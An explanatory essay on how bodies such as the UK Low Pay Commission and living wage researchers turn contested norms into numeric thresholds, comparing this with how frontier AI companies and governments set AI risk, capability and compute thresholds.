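# How institutions turn contested norms into numbers, and what this means for AI risk thresholds

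## What a numeric threshold settles and what it leaves open

A numeric threshold is a value, chosen in advance, at which someone has to act. For example, a town closes its riverside road when the river reaches a mark on a gauge, and an employer who offers less than the minimum wage has to raise the offer. Many thresholds stand in for a contested norm, a standard that people agree on in general but define differently, such as "a decent living" or "acceptable risk". Wage boards, statistical offices, health services and safety regulators have set such numbers for decades. In 2023, some companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to do something similar by publishing the points at which they would consider a system too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

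People can sincerely share a principle about pay and still disagree about the wage it requires. Few would reject the principle that no one who works should be poor. Ojiambo (2024), who heads the UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative for business, describes a living wage as one that workers earn in normal hours and that gives them and their families a decent standard of living. This definition contains no figure, and people agree less once someone proposes one. After large American retailers and restaurants raised their pay in 2021, Fortune's *$15 an hour isn't enough* (2021) called the rises a step in the right direction but argued that $15 was still "not a living wage for most Americans". An Oxfam writer had noted in a piece for SOCAP Global (2017) that most people agree food, housing and clothes belong in the calculation but disagree about what else "decent" includes, and that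 the answer can also vary with family size, the number of earners and local prices.

### The parts of a threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold has to choose a measure (what to count) and a level (the value at which something must happen). Public argument tends to be about the level, but the measure matters as much. A minimum wage applies to pay per hour, so an employer can comply fully while a worker on twelve hours a week stays poor. A minimum household income would cover that case, but employers would find it far harder to apply.

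You can't tell how strict a safety limit is without knowing what it counts. Aviation authorities count failures per flight-hour and nuclear regulators count accidents per reactor-year, according to a review of several industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper also describes how American regulators changed their limits for rocket launches. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers together. The number more than tripled, but the total risk allowed rose only slightly, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

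A threshold requires four choices besides the measure and the level. Someone must have the authority to set the number, and someone must decide what evidence shows that an activity has crossed it, such as payslips, crash statistics or a laboratory test. Crossing the threshold must also have a consequence, which can range from a duty to file a report to an outright ban. The consequence affects what level is sensible, because a threshold that only triggers a closer look can be much lower than one that stops a business from trading. Finally, because prices, technologies and opinions change, the institution needs a way to revise the number and a rule about who may do it.

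People can agree on one of these parts and disagree on the next. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the most support, with an average of 1.56. Most respondents also wanted companies to disclose a breach, but they did not agree on what else a company should do after one, or on how to justify any particular level. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical or semi-numerical.

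A published number fixes the point of action before the results come in, which makes it harder for a company to look at an uncomfortable result and decide that it was acceptable all along. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments for explicit limits on risk. But they also note that a company that can no longer argue about the limit has more reason to produce a low risk estimate. Some of the dispute then moves from what the limit should be to whether the evidence supports the estimate.

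### How far evidence goes

Evidence narrows the range of defensible thresholds. A "living wage" that does not cover rent and food is too low on almost any view of decency, and a survey of prices will show this. Within that range, the choice depends on how much weight to give competing considerations. Koessler and colleagues name three trade-offs a regulator faces when deciding how much risk to accept: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of prevention should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Two engineers may agree that a plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a given neighbour and still disagree about whether it should run.

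Safety regulators' limits partly support this. Many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that this is because they copied one another. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood they accept varies by a factor of a hundred thousand, from one in a million in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances to one in a hundred billion in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how much the activities benefit society or how much it costs to make them safer. But a regulator who allows for those differences is already weighing lives against benefits and costs, and accident statistics can't determine how much weight each should get.

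Regulators have tried to base the acceptable level of risk on data. Some have inferred it from the risks people run in everyday life, such as driving. This inference is shaky because people choose to drive but may have had no say in whether a chemical works operates near them. Cost-benefit analysis looks more promising because it appears to derive the level from measured quantities, but few regulators seem to have used it systematically. Shipping regulators, the notable exception, calculated how much benefit to society must accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and estimated the benefits from company revenues. Each step is reasonable, but another analyst could have chosen differently. For example, revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific advances.

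This sort of calculation still contains value judgements, but they are in the inputs, where fewer readers will look. Specialists from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed this problem at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's summary of the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records their view that setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough" and therefore involves many value judgements, which a precise probability can conceal.

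### Formula, commission and bargaining

Institutions still have to arrive at a number, and they have three broad procedures for doing so.

An institution can set a threshold by formula, writing the rule once and then calculating the level from new data. A poverty line at 60 per cent of median income, for example, rises whenever the median does. All the judgement goes into choosing the median and the 60 per cent, and nobody has to revisit those choices each year. This is convenient, but it also means the formula will keep producing figures long after the reasons for it have lapsed.

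A commission is a group that a government or other body appoints to hear evidence and recommend a level. Its members can weigh considerations that no formula can include, and can explain their reasoning in a report. Their recommendation depends a good deal on who picks them and on their remit, the written instructions they receive before they start.

Two sides can bargain without agreeing on the right answer. Even with opposed interests, a drug manufacturer and a health service can settle on a figure that each prefers to having no deal. That figure partly reflects which side could more easily do without a deal, and people who took no part in the bargaining have no special reason to accept it.

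Real institutions mix the three. For example, the UK minimum wage comes from a commission that includes employers and trade unionists, and its remit has contained a target tied to median earnings. People also write the formulas, and may do so in a committee or as part of a political deal.

### Risk and the three kinds of AI threshold

In safety regulation, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. An activity with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people has one expected death a year (0.001 × 1,000 = 1), the same as an activity that kills exactly one person every year. Many regulators nonetheless treat the two cases differently, with one limit for the death of an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. They often write the second limit as a series of pairs, each made up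 of a number of deaths, N, and the highest yearly frequency, F, they will accept for accidents that kill N or more people.

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Under a well-known threshold in American aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template with the numbers left blank, under which a system must not make cybercriminals more than X percentage points more likely to cause Y amount of economic damage. The template limits marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world without that system.

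A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, quotes an example from OpenAI. A model reaches the company's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic relevant training "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. The threshold contains no number, so whether a model meets it depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "meaningful".

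A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or extra scrutiny apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. General-purpose models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

The three kinds of threshold differ in how close they come to harm and how easily they can be measured. A developer can forecast training compute before training begins, but compute is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that better algorithms may allow developers to build high-risk systems with less computation than experts once thought necessary. *The California Report on Frontier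 AI Policy* (2025) accordingly advises lawmakers not to use training compute alone. Capability tests come closer to harm, but they mostly show that it is possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says these tests often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely harm is, such as who might want to attack and with what means. Risk estimates address harm directly, but they rest largely on modelling and expert opinion because there have been few past incidents to learn from.

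### What AI companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen technology companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to publish a safety framework stating its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them.

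The text deals with every part of a threshold, though it leaves the main choices to the companies.

| Part | What the signatories agreed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other risk factors | Which of these a company uses |
| Level | The point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | How likely and how severe a harm that means |
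| Authority | Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" | Whom to trust, and how much their input counts |
| Evidence | Risk assessments, including before deployment, with outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Which tests are good enough |
| Consequence | Reduce the risk or, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Any check on the company's own view of the risk that remains |
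| Revision | Approaches may change, if the company gives its reasons in public | Whether anyone can block a looser threshold |

The companies also promised to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined all twelve frameworks and found that none documented a process for setting the company's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept, or expressed that tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not give the other half of a risk threshold, the probability of such harm it would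 accept. Some of these frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's has gone from version 2.2 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, the UK government announced at the close. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that there was still no single authoritative and generally accepted set in January 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish their approach to defining thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds.

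Setting a risk threshold takes both technical knowledge and a judgement about how much danger other people should bear, which makes it harder to defend letting developers set their own. Developers know their own systems best, but governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse a model and how well society could withstand it. A developer also earns money from releasing a model, while many of the people a cyberattack or an epidemic would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but hold that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define them. Legitimacy here means that even people who disagree with a decision have reason to accept it, and theories differ on where it comes from.

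The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed rejected one of the 98 statements most firmly, that AI companies alone should set thresholds, with an average score of −1.43. Leaving the task to companies for now and to governments later scored −1.03, and giving it to governments alone scored −0.42. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion, because the sample came largely from the OECD's own network of AI experts and fewer than half of those invited took part. The respondents generally wanted several kinds of stakeholders to set thresholds together, which leaves open how people with different interests would agree on a level.

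## Commissions: how the UK minimum wage is set

The United Kingdom has had a legal minimum wage since 1999. Each year the Low Pay Commission, an independent public body, gathers evidence and recommends a rate to ministers, who make the final decision. People disagree about how high the lowest wage should be and how many jobs, if any, the country should risk to raise it, but the Commission still has to recommend a specific figure.

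Since 2016 the government has called the main rate, which now applies to workers aged 21 and over, the National Living Wage. Despite the name, it is not based on what a household needs to live on. A separate, voluntary scheme does start from living costs, and its rate is due to rise to at least £14.10 an hour, according to MoneySavingExpert's *Real living wage to increase to at least £14.10 an hour* (2026). The legal rate was £12.71 when the rise was announced.

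### The Commission's year

The Commission has nine members: three from employer backgrounds, three from organisations that represent workers, and three who are independent, including the chair (Low Pay Commission, *LPC 2021 uprating report*, 2021).

The Commission's year begins when the government sends it a remit. In 2026 the remit came on 16 March, with a covering letter from the business secretary, Peter Kyle, praising the Commission's "tri-partite model" and its commitment to "both evidence and consensus" (*Letter from Peter Kyle to Low Pay Commission remit 2026*). On 1 April, the day new rates take effect, the Commission published early estimates for the following year. It also invited employers, unions and anyone else to send evidence by 26 June (Low Pay Commission, *LPC consultation letter 2026*). Besides these submissions, it uses official statistics on pay and jobs, commissions research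 from outside economists, and talks to workers and employers directly.

The members settle the rates in October, when the latest official wage figures run to August. They look for a single set of rates that all nine can support. They agreed on one every year from their first report in 1998 to 2021, and the Low Pay Commission's *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates* (2025) again presented "the agreed view of the whole Commission". The chair sends the advice to the prime minister and the business secretary by the end of October. Ministers can reject it, but they accepted the 2026 recommendations in full, and the new rates took effect in April 2026.

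This is a kind of bargaining, but neither side can call a strike or close a factory, and both argue from the same evidence. Each has a reason to compromise, since a split Commission would probably leave ministers freer to pick their own number. People outside the Commission value the arrangement even when they dislike the result. Usdaw, the shopworkers' union, called the Commission's role "critical", and the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, an employers' body, said the Commission's make-up helped people accept the policy. The Low Pay Commission's *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) quotes both.

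Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, called for the Commission's abolition in 2026, and the welfare secretary defended it (Norman, *Starmer ally defends minimum wage quango after Rishi Sunak jab*, 2026). Customers and people looking for work, who may bear part of the cost of a higher wage, also have no seats of their own on the Commission.

### From open judgement to a target

Until 2015 the remit contained no number. In 2014 the government asked for rates that would "help as many low-paid workers as possible" without damaging their employment prospects, and the members decided how to balance the two. They were cautious about the October 2013 rate because they expected slow growth and weak pay rises. A year later they judged that the economic recovery should allow a rise in real terms, and recommended 3 per cent, as the Low Pay Commission's *The government accepts wage rate recommendations*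 records.

The Low Pay Commission tracks the minimum wage as a share of median hourly pay, which it calls the "bite". Between 1999 and 2015 the bite rose from 45.6 to 52.5 per cent. The Commission has since said that bodies like it tend to move slowly partly because they rely on evidence, and evidence about the effects of a much higher wage mostly appears only after someone has introduced one. A government that wants faster increases therefore has to push for them itself and "accept some risk".

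In July 2015 George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commission to aim for 60 per cent of median pay by 2020 for workers aged 25 and over. The figure came from a 2014 report by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank. George Bain, the Commission's first chair, led the report's expert panel, which called 60 per cent "a reasonable lodestar", partly because it would put the UK in about the top third of developed economies. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected the policy to reduce employment by about 60,000 jobs by 2020, within a range of 20,000 to 110,000. Osborne quoted the central estimate in his Budget speech and contrasted it with a forecast of almost a million more jobs overall. He went ahead despite the expected loss, whereas the Commission's earlier remit had been to avoid any damage to employment.

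The next target, two-thirds of median pay by 2024, came instead from a statistical convention. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treats pay below two-thirds of the median as low pay, so a minimum wage at that level would "end low pay" by definition. The Treasury commissioned a review of the international evidence from the economist Arin Dube, who saw room to explore a range from 60 per cent to two-thirds. But by the time the review came out in November 2019, a Chancellor had already pledged the top of that range. The Low Pay Commission said it had taken no view on the level or timing of a new target, and asked instead for the freedom to depart from the target path if the economy weakened.

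Sunak, who was Chancellor by then, adopted the target in March 2020 and granted some of that freedom through an "emergency brake", which let the Commission recommend that the government review the target or its date if the evidence warranted it. The Commission could also recommend a smaller increase one year and a larger one the next, although it had less room to do this as 2024 approached.

### Two-thirds of an unknown number

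A target based on median pay sounds like a simple formula, but the members have to choose a rate before anyone knows the median it will be compared with. The Low Pay Commission describes how it fills the gap:

1. It takes median hourly pay in April from the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings, whose results arrive about six months later.
2. It carries that figure forward to August using the growth in average weekly pay.
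3. It uses independent forecasts of pay growth to extend the estimate to the target date.
4. It multiplies the result by two-thirds.

Each step can introduce an error. The survey covers only a sample of workers. Weekly pay falls when employers cut hours, even if nobody's hourly rate changes, so this measure is least reliable in a recession. Forecasters have tended to underestimate wage growth in recent years, which led the Commission to recommend rates below the target.

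Before the 2025 rate was set, the Office for National Statistics introduced a new method for the pay survey, and the sample now included more high earners. This raised the measured median without anyone receiving a pay rise. If a survey puts the median at £18.00, a two-thirds rule requires a minimum wage of £12.00; if a better sample puts it at £18.30, the same rule requires £12.20. Under the remit of the time, the change fed into the minimum wage "in a mechanical way" (Cominetti, 2026, *It's good to be flexible*). Cominetti writes for the Resolution Foundation, the think tank behind the original 60 per cent.

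The rate rose 6.7 per cent, from £11.44 to £12.21, partly because of the new method and partly because wages had grown faster than forecasters expected. The rise came at a bad time for employers, whose National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages, also went up.

The larger rise is defensible if the new survey was more accurate, because that would mean the old one had understated the median and low-paid workers had been getting less than the promised two-thirds. But ministers had chosen two-thirds, and the OBR had estimated the resulting job losses, using the old figures, and nobody had decided that a bigger increase was worth the additional risk to jobs.

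### The October 2026 decision

For the 2026 rate, the government asked the Commission to ensure that the wage did not fall below two-thirds of median earnings. The UK government's *Low Pay Commission Remit 2026* (2026), which governed the 2027 rate, instead made two-thirds "the key reference point", which the members were to consider alongside the labour market, the cost of living, the effect on businesses and wider economic conditions. The government didn't say how much weight to give each factor.

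The Low Pay Commission's *2026 Uprating report* (2026), published in April, projected that two-thirds of median pay in October 2027 would be between £13.02 and £13.34, with a central estimate of £13.18. The Commission warned that these figures were more uncertain than usual because forecasts did not yet reflect a recent conflict in the Middle East. The pay survey published in October showed that median hourly pay had grown by 5.9 per cent in the year to April. The Commission then raised its estimate to £13.44, according to EconoTimes' *UK National Living Wage to Rise 3.9% to £13.21, Below LPC Benchmark* (2026). The new estimate was 10p above the top of the April range, and reaching it would have required a 5.7 per cent rise in the minimum wage.

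Other figures supported a lower minimum wage rate. Growth in average earnings was 3.7 per cent by August, and the typical forecast for 2027 was 3.3 per cent. Job vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic, and hiring was especially weak in shops and hospitality. According to EconoTimes, the Commission's chair, Philippa Stroud, said the economy had grown faster than expected but employers were not hiring more as a result.

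The Commission recommended £13.21, a rise of 3.9 per cent, and the government accepted it. If £13.44 is two-thirds of the expected median, the median is £20.16 and £13.21 is about 65.5 per cent of it. The Commission could not have recommended this rate under the previous year's remit. The rate is 23p an hour below £13.44, or about £478 a year less for someone who works 40 hours a week.

The final figure of £13.21 was still only 3p above what the Commission expected in April. In effect, the members declined to pass on a late upward revision like the one that raised the 2025 rate. They also expected £13.21 to keep up with prices, since it was above the range implied by their inflation forecasts.

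The Commission used the same freedom on the rate for 18- to 20-year-olds. The government wants to raise this rate to the adult one, and Cominetti estimates that closing the gap by 2029 would have required a rise of roughly 10 per cent in 2027. The Commission instead paused the process because youth employment had deteriorated.

Cominetti welcomed both decisions. Workers' representatives had told the Commission that low-paid households remained under pressure, while the trade body UKHospitality warned that its members would struggle to absorb another rise without lower taxes, as Lutrario reported in *Hospitality faces further wage pressure* (2026). Greater flexibility also makes planning harder for employers, who had used the Commission's published path towards its target to set budgets and price long contracts. To predict the rate, they now have to predict how the Commission's nine members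 will weigh the state of the economy.

### What happened to jobs

Economists usually express the effect on jobs as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in affected workers' employment for each 1 per cent that the minimum wage adds to their average pay. If minimum-wage workers get 10 per cent more in a year when everyone else gets 8 per cent, the policy has added about 2 per cent. An elasticity of −0.15 would then imply a 0.3 per cent fall in those workers' employment.

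The OBR assumed an elasticity of −0.4 in its 2015 forecast. The minimum wage reached 60 per cent of the median with little sign of job losses, so the OBR lowered its assumption to −0.3 for the next target. The Low Pay Commission puts most weight on a study it commissioned from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which found −0.17 for the years before the pandemic. That estimate was not statistically significant, so the true effect may have been zero. The Commission's own analysis of the same period found a slight increase in employment. Dube has collected 97 studies, most of them American, from nine countries, and their median estimate is −0.15.

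Between April 2016 and April 2025, weekly pay in National Living Wage jobs held by people aged 25 and over rose by 20 per cent after inflation, compared with 4 per cent for the median in other jobs. Employers most often responded by accepting lower profits or raising prices. Some asked staff to work harder or withdrew benefits such as paid breaks, and employment figures don't measure these drawbacks for workers.

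This is good evidence that the rise to 60 per cent did little harm, but weaker support for going beyond two-thirds, because the late 2010s were an unusually good time to try the policy. The OBR had expected employment to grow by 0.9 million between 2015 and 2020. It grew by about 1.9 million, so anyone who lost a job had a better chance of finding another.

The move from 60 per cent to two-thirds took place during and after the pandemic, when lockdowns hit many low-paying industries and fewer people answered the official employment survey. One method that had produced an elasticity of +0.47 for 2015 to 2019 gave −0.72 for 2019 to 2025. The Commission plausibly attributes the second figure to the pandemic. The most recent increases are therefore the ones economists understand least, even though they are the most relevant to predicting the effects of a higher wage. Evidence from other countries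 is of limited help, because among advanced economies only France and New Zealand have a higher bite.

### Why the Commission named no economic test

In 2025 the government asked the Low Pay Commission what criteria the country would have to meet before the target could go above two-thirds. In its June 2026 reply, the Commission declined to list conditions, such as a minimum rate of economic growth or a maximum rate of unemployment, and called the choice of a target "a political one".

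It had two practical reasons. The first target had succeeded while growth and productivity were weak, so past experience did not show that either had to reach a particular level. And targets are typically set four or five years ahead, so ministers would have to rely on forecasts of whether the conditions would hold. In March 2026 the OBR expected 1.1 million more people in work by early 2031, which is more than it had predicted in 2015 and seems to favour another target. But the first target may have worked only because employment grew twice as fast as predicted, and no forecast could have shown that.

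Even with better forecasts, ministers would still have had to decide how many lost jobs a higher wage was worth. The Commission concluded that "what really matters is the Government's risk appetite", or, in AI safety terms, its risk tolerance. Osborne had given some indication of his own when he quoted the figure of 60,000 jobs.

The Commission could show ministers what they would be choosing between. It modelled eleven targets, one for each percentage point from 65 to 75 per cent of median pay, with 2029 as an illustrative date. It combined each target with four elasticities, two starting ages for the adult rate and four assumptions about how far pay rises spread to workers just above the minimum, which makes 352 scenarios. The estimates below use an elasticity of −0.15 for workers aged 21 and over and −0.25 for those aged 18 to 20. They compare employment with a case in which low-paid workers'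 wages grow only as fast as the median.

| Target, as a share of median pay | Adult rate starts at 21: jobs of over-21s | Adult rate starts at 18: jobs of over-21s | Adult rate starts at 18: jobs of 18- to 20-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | −22,000 to −29,000 | +9,000 to +16,000 | −17,000 |
| 70% | −50,000 to −67,000 | −12,000 to −29,000 | −23,000 to −24,000 |
| 75% | −123,000 to −165,000 | −82,000 to −123,000 | −39,000 to −41,000 |

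The starting age matters because younger workers earn less. Including them lowers the median, so the same percentage of the median gives a lower minimum wage. Lowering the starting age therefore protects jobs for older workers but puts more 18- to 20-year-olds at risk of losing theirs, because their minimum rises sharply. A government could change who bears the risk without changing the percentage it announces.

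The choice of elasticity matters even more. With the pessimistic figure of −0.72, the losses in the first column would be almost five times as large, or close to 800,000 jobs at the upper end. With +0.47, employment would rise. The Commission considers the smaller losses more likely, but the model cannot be used to predict which elasticity will hold at a wage the UK has never had. The model also leaves out the state of the economy.

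Some of the other results depended less on these assumptions. Even a target of 75 per cent would add no more than 0.3 percentage points to annual inflation. The effect on poverty would also be small. In modelling for the Commission, a 20 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced child poverty by 0.4 percentage points. Most poor households include nobody who earns the National Living Wage, and many of those who earn it work part-time or live with someone who earns more.

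### What employers and unions object to

Employers object mainly to having a target at all. The Association of Convenience Stores told the Commission that "arbitrary or politically motivated targets" should not drive the rate. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) argued that the wage should be free to fall below two-thirds and that narrowing the gap between low and middle earners had reached its limits as a way to reduce inequality. Employers also say that smaller pay gaps give staff less reason to become supervisors. Yet some employers want to know future rates well in advance, which is hard to provide without a target.

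Unions object to stopping at two-thirds. The Trades Union Congress wants 75 per cent, and Usdaw says the minimum should cover the basic cost of living for someone in full-time work. Their case rests partly on the Commission's record, since the wage would probably be lower today if ministers had never set targets. If the Commission went back to setting the rate without a target, progress might again be as slow as it was before 2015.

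The Low Pay Commission sets out two compromises. The government could treat two-thirds of median earnings as a floor and let the Commission go higher when the evidence allows, or it could announce a higher target without a date. The Commission had already rejected a rate linked to prices, regional rates and a wage based on a basket of household goods, because it found each too complicated or too slow to respond to the economy.

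### Germany's commission and its parliament

Germany gives a similar body more formal power. Parliament set the country's first general minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, from January 2015 and left later changes to a commission. Employers and unions have three votes each, two academics advise without voting, and the chair votes only if the two sides cannot agree. The government can adopt or decline the commission's proposal but cannot substitute a different figure. Under the Minimum Wage Act, the members must also use past growth in the wages negotiated by unions and employers as a guide.

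These rules bind the government, but parliament can override them by passing another law. The Social Democrats promised a €12 minimum wage in the 2021 election campaign and then led the new coalition. Parliament raised the wage to €12 from October 2022, although the commission's schedule had taken it only to €10.45. In 2023 the commission's chair and employers outvoted the unions to propose €12.41 for 2024 and €12.82 for 2025, and the unions condemned the increases as far too small.

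In 2025, politicians put pressure on the commission instead of legislating. A new coalition agreement described €15 as achievable in 2026. The commission unanimously proposed €13.90 for 2026 and €14.60 for 2027, and the government adopted both.

British ministers have had less need for such confrontations because they can rewrite the remit each year before the members meet. This has helped the Commission to keep agreeing, but only on a rate within the limits ministers set. Employers and unions never jointly chose the targets of 60 per cent or two-thirds, and the employers who sign the recommendation each October may belong to organisations that oppose the current target.

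## Household budgets: how a living wage is calculated

A living wage calculation starts from what a household needs to spend, whereas the Low Pay Commission's targets start from what other workers earn. Researchers list the goods and services a household needs, price them, and work out what hourly pay would cover the total. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Making the Living Wage* (2016), this focus on household needs is the main difference between a living wage and a legal minimum, which governments often set with the effect on jobs in mind.

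The Resolution Foundation's *Calculating the real living wage 2022* (2022) noted that turning the idea of a living wage into a rate takes many "data, assumptions and judgements". The list of needs gives only a budget, and converting that into an hourly wage requires deciding which families to include, what state support they get and how many hours they work.

### From a weekly budget to an hourly wage

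In its simplest form, the calculation is:

hourly wage = (weekly budget − weekly benefits) ÷ share of pay left after tax ÷ weekly hours worked

Suppose a couple with two young children needs £740 a week before childcare, receives £100 in benefits and keeps 80p of every £1 earned. (These numbers are invented.) If one parent works 40 hours and the other stays at home, the working parent has to earn £640 after tax, or £800 before tax, which is £20 an hour. If both parents work, they also have to pay for childcare, but they can spread the total cost over more hours of paid work.

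| Who works | Weekly childcare | Earnings needed before tax | Total hours | Hourly wage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent, 30 hours | £0 | £800 | 30 | £26.67 |
| One parent, 40 hours | £0 | £800 | 40 | £20.00 |
| One parent 40 hours, the other 20 | £32 | £840 | 60 | £14.00 |
| Both parents, 40 hours each | £80 | £900 | 80 | £11.25 |

The family eats the same food and lives in the same home in every row, yet the highest wage is more than twice the lowest. A wage based on two full-time earners is too low for any family in which a parent stays at home, but many employers would refuse to pay a wage based on one earner. Real calculations are harder than this one because benefits shrink as pay rises, so researchers need a computer model of the tax and benefit system to find the wage at which the family's income covers its costs.

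### Who decides what a household needs

In the UK, members of the public decide what the household budget must include. Since 2008, researchers at Loughborough University have run discussion groups to produce the Minimum Income Standard, the income a household needs for a minimum socially acceptable standard of living. The original groups decided that this standard of living includes what people need to take part in society, as well as food, clothes and shelter.

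The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) describes the latest round. Thirteen groups of seven to nine people met in cities across the UK between October 2025 and February 2026. Each group consisted of people from the type of household under discussion, such as pensioners, or parents for households with children. The researchers look for a mix of social and ethnic backgrounds and recruit new people each time.

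The researchers describe an imaginary person and ask the group to discuss that person's needs rather than their own. Group members picture walking around the person's home and say what should be there, how good it should be, where to buy it and how long it should last. A nutritionist turns the group's meals into a weekly menu and suggests changes to meet healthy-eating guidelines. Other experts work out how much energy the home would use. Later groups check and amend the lists, and the researchers price the items in shops.

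Groups reach agreement through discussion, and if one group can't agree, the researchers take the question to the next. Groups write the lists from scratch every four years, most recently in 2024, and review them after two years. In a review, an item stays as it is unless the group agrees on a change and gives a clear reason for it. When one man in Bristol wondered whether hair braiding was a luxury, a woman with mixed-heritage children replied that they needed it, and the budget still covers it. The 2026 groups added a £5.99 streaming subscription for working-age adults without children, partly because people talk about what they have watched. The budget for families with children includes a second-hand car, while other households get enough for buses and the occasional taxi.

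The biggest change in 2026 was in housing. Earlier groups had placed families and pensioners in social housing, which has lower rents. The new groups still considered social housing good enough, but no longer thought people could get it within a reasonable time. In Mansfield, the expected wait for a home with three or more bedrooms was 75.5 years. The researchers therefore switched these households to private renting, which raised the budgeted rent for families with children by half. The minimum became more expensive even though participants had not become more demanding, and many of them thought private tenancies less secure.

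About a hundred people took part in the 2026 review, which is too few for an opinion poll. But a poll would only have counted how many people thought braiding was a luxury, and nobody would have had to answer the woman in Bristol. More than 160 groups have now worked on the standard, and they commonly come to agree, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on who took part. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because review groups start from a list that earlier groups wrote and need a consensus to change it.

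The groups say only what a household needs, and leave it to others to decide what an employer should pay. A public panel on AI risk would probably face a similar gap between the harm its members refuse to accept and the test a developer has to run.

### From the budget to the Real Living Wage

The Real Living Wage is a voluntary rate that the Living Wage Foundation, a campaigning organisation, asks employers to pay. The Resolution Foundation calculates it, and a separate body, the Living Wage Commission, oversees the method. This oversight involves "judgements about how to incorporate policy changes and new sources of data", according to the Living Wage Foundation's *Living Wage Commission*.

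*Calculating the Real Living Wage* (Cominetti and Murphy, 2025) describes how the Resolution Foundation calculated the rate that year. The foundation took the cost of food, clothing, energy and social activities from the Minimum Income Standard. For rent, childcare, council tax and travel, it used separate figures for London and the rest of the UK. It then calculated the wage each of 17 family types would need and averaged the results, weighting each by how common that type is in the working-age population. A single person's needs therefore affect the rate more than those of a couple with four children.

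The calculation used to assume that every adult worked 37.5 hours a week. In 2023 the Living Wage Commission began to phase in more realistic hours of 22 for single parents and 28 for second earners in families with children. This raised the rate, for the same reason that the wage in the invented example rises from £11.25 to £14 when one parent goes part-time. The new hours are based on how much low-earning parents actually work, although some of them may work part-time only because they cannot find childcare or longer shifts.

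The model also assumes that families claim every benefit they are entitled to, so families who don't will fall short. Because it takes benefits and taxes into account, the rate depends on government policy. Limiting some benefits to a family's first two children added 5p to the underlying UK rate in 2025, while a cut in employees' National Insurance had reduced the rate by 3.5 per cent the year before. In effect, participating employers make up part of what families lose when the government cuts benefits or raises their taxes, and pay less when benefits rise or taxes fall.

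A "shock absorber" then limits the yearly change to the July inflation rate plus or minus three percentage points. Inflation was 3.8 per cent in July 2025, so the rates could rise by between 0.8 and 6.8 per cent. The underlying calculation gave a larger increase, so the limit applied and the UK rate rose 6.7 per cent to £13.45, after rounding to the nearest 5p.

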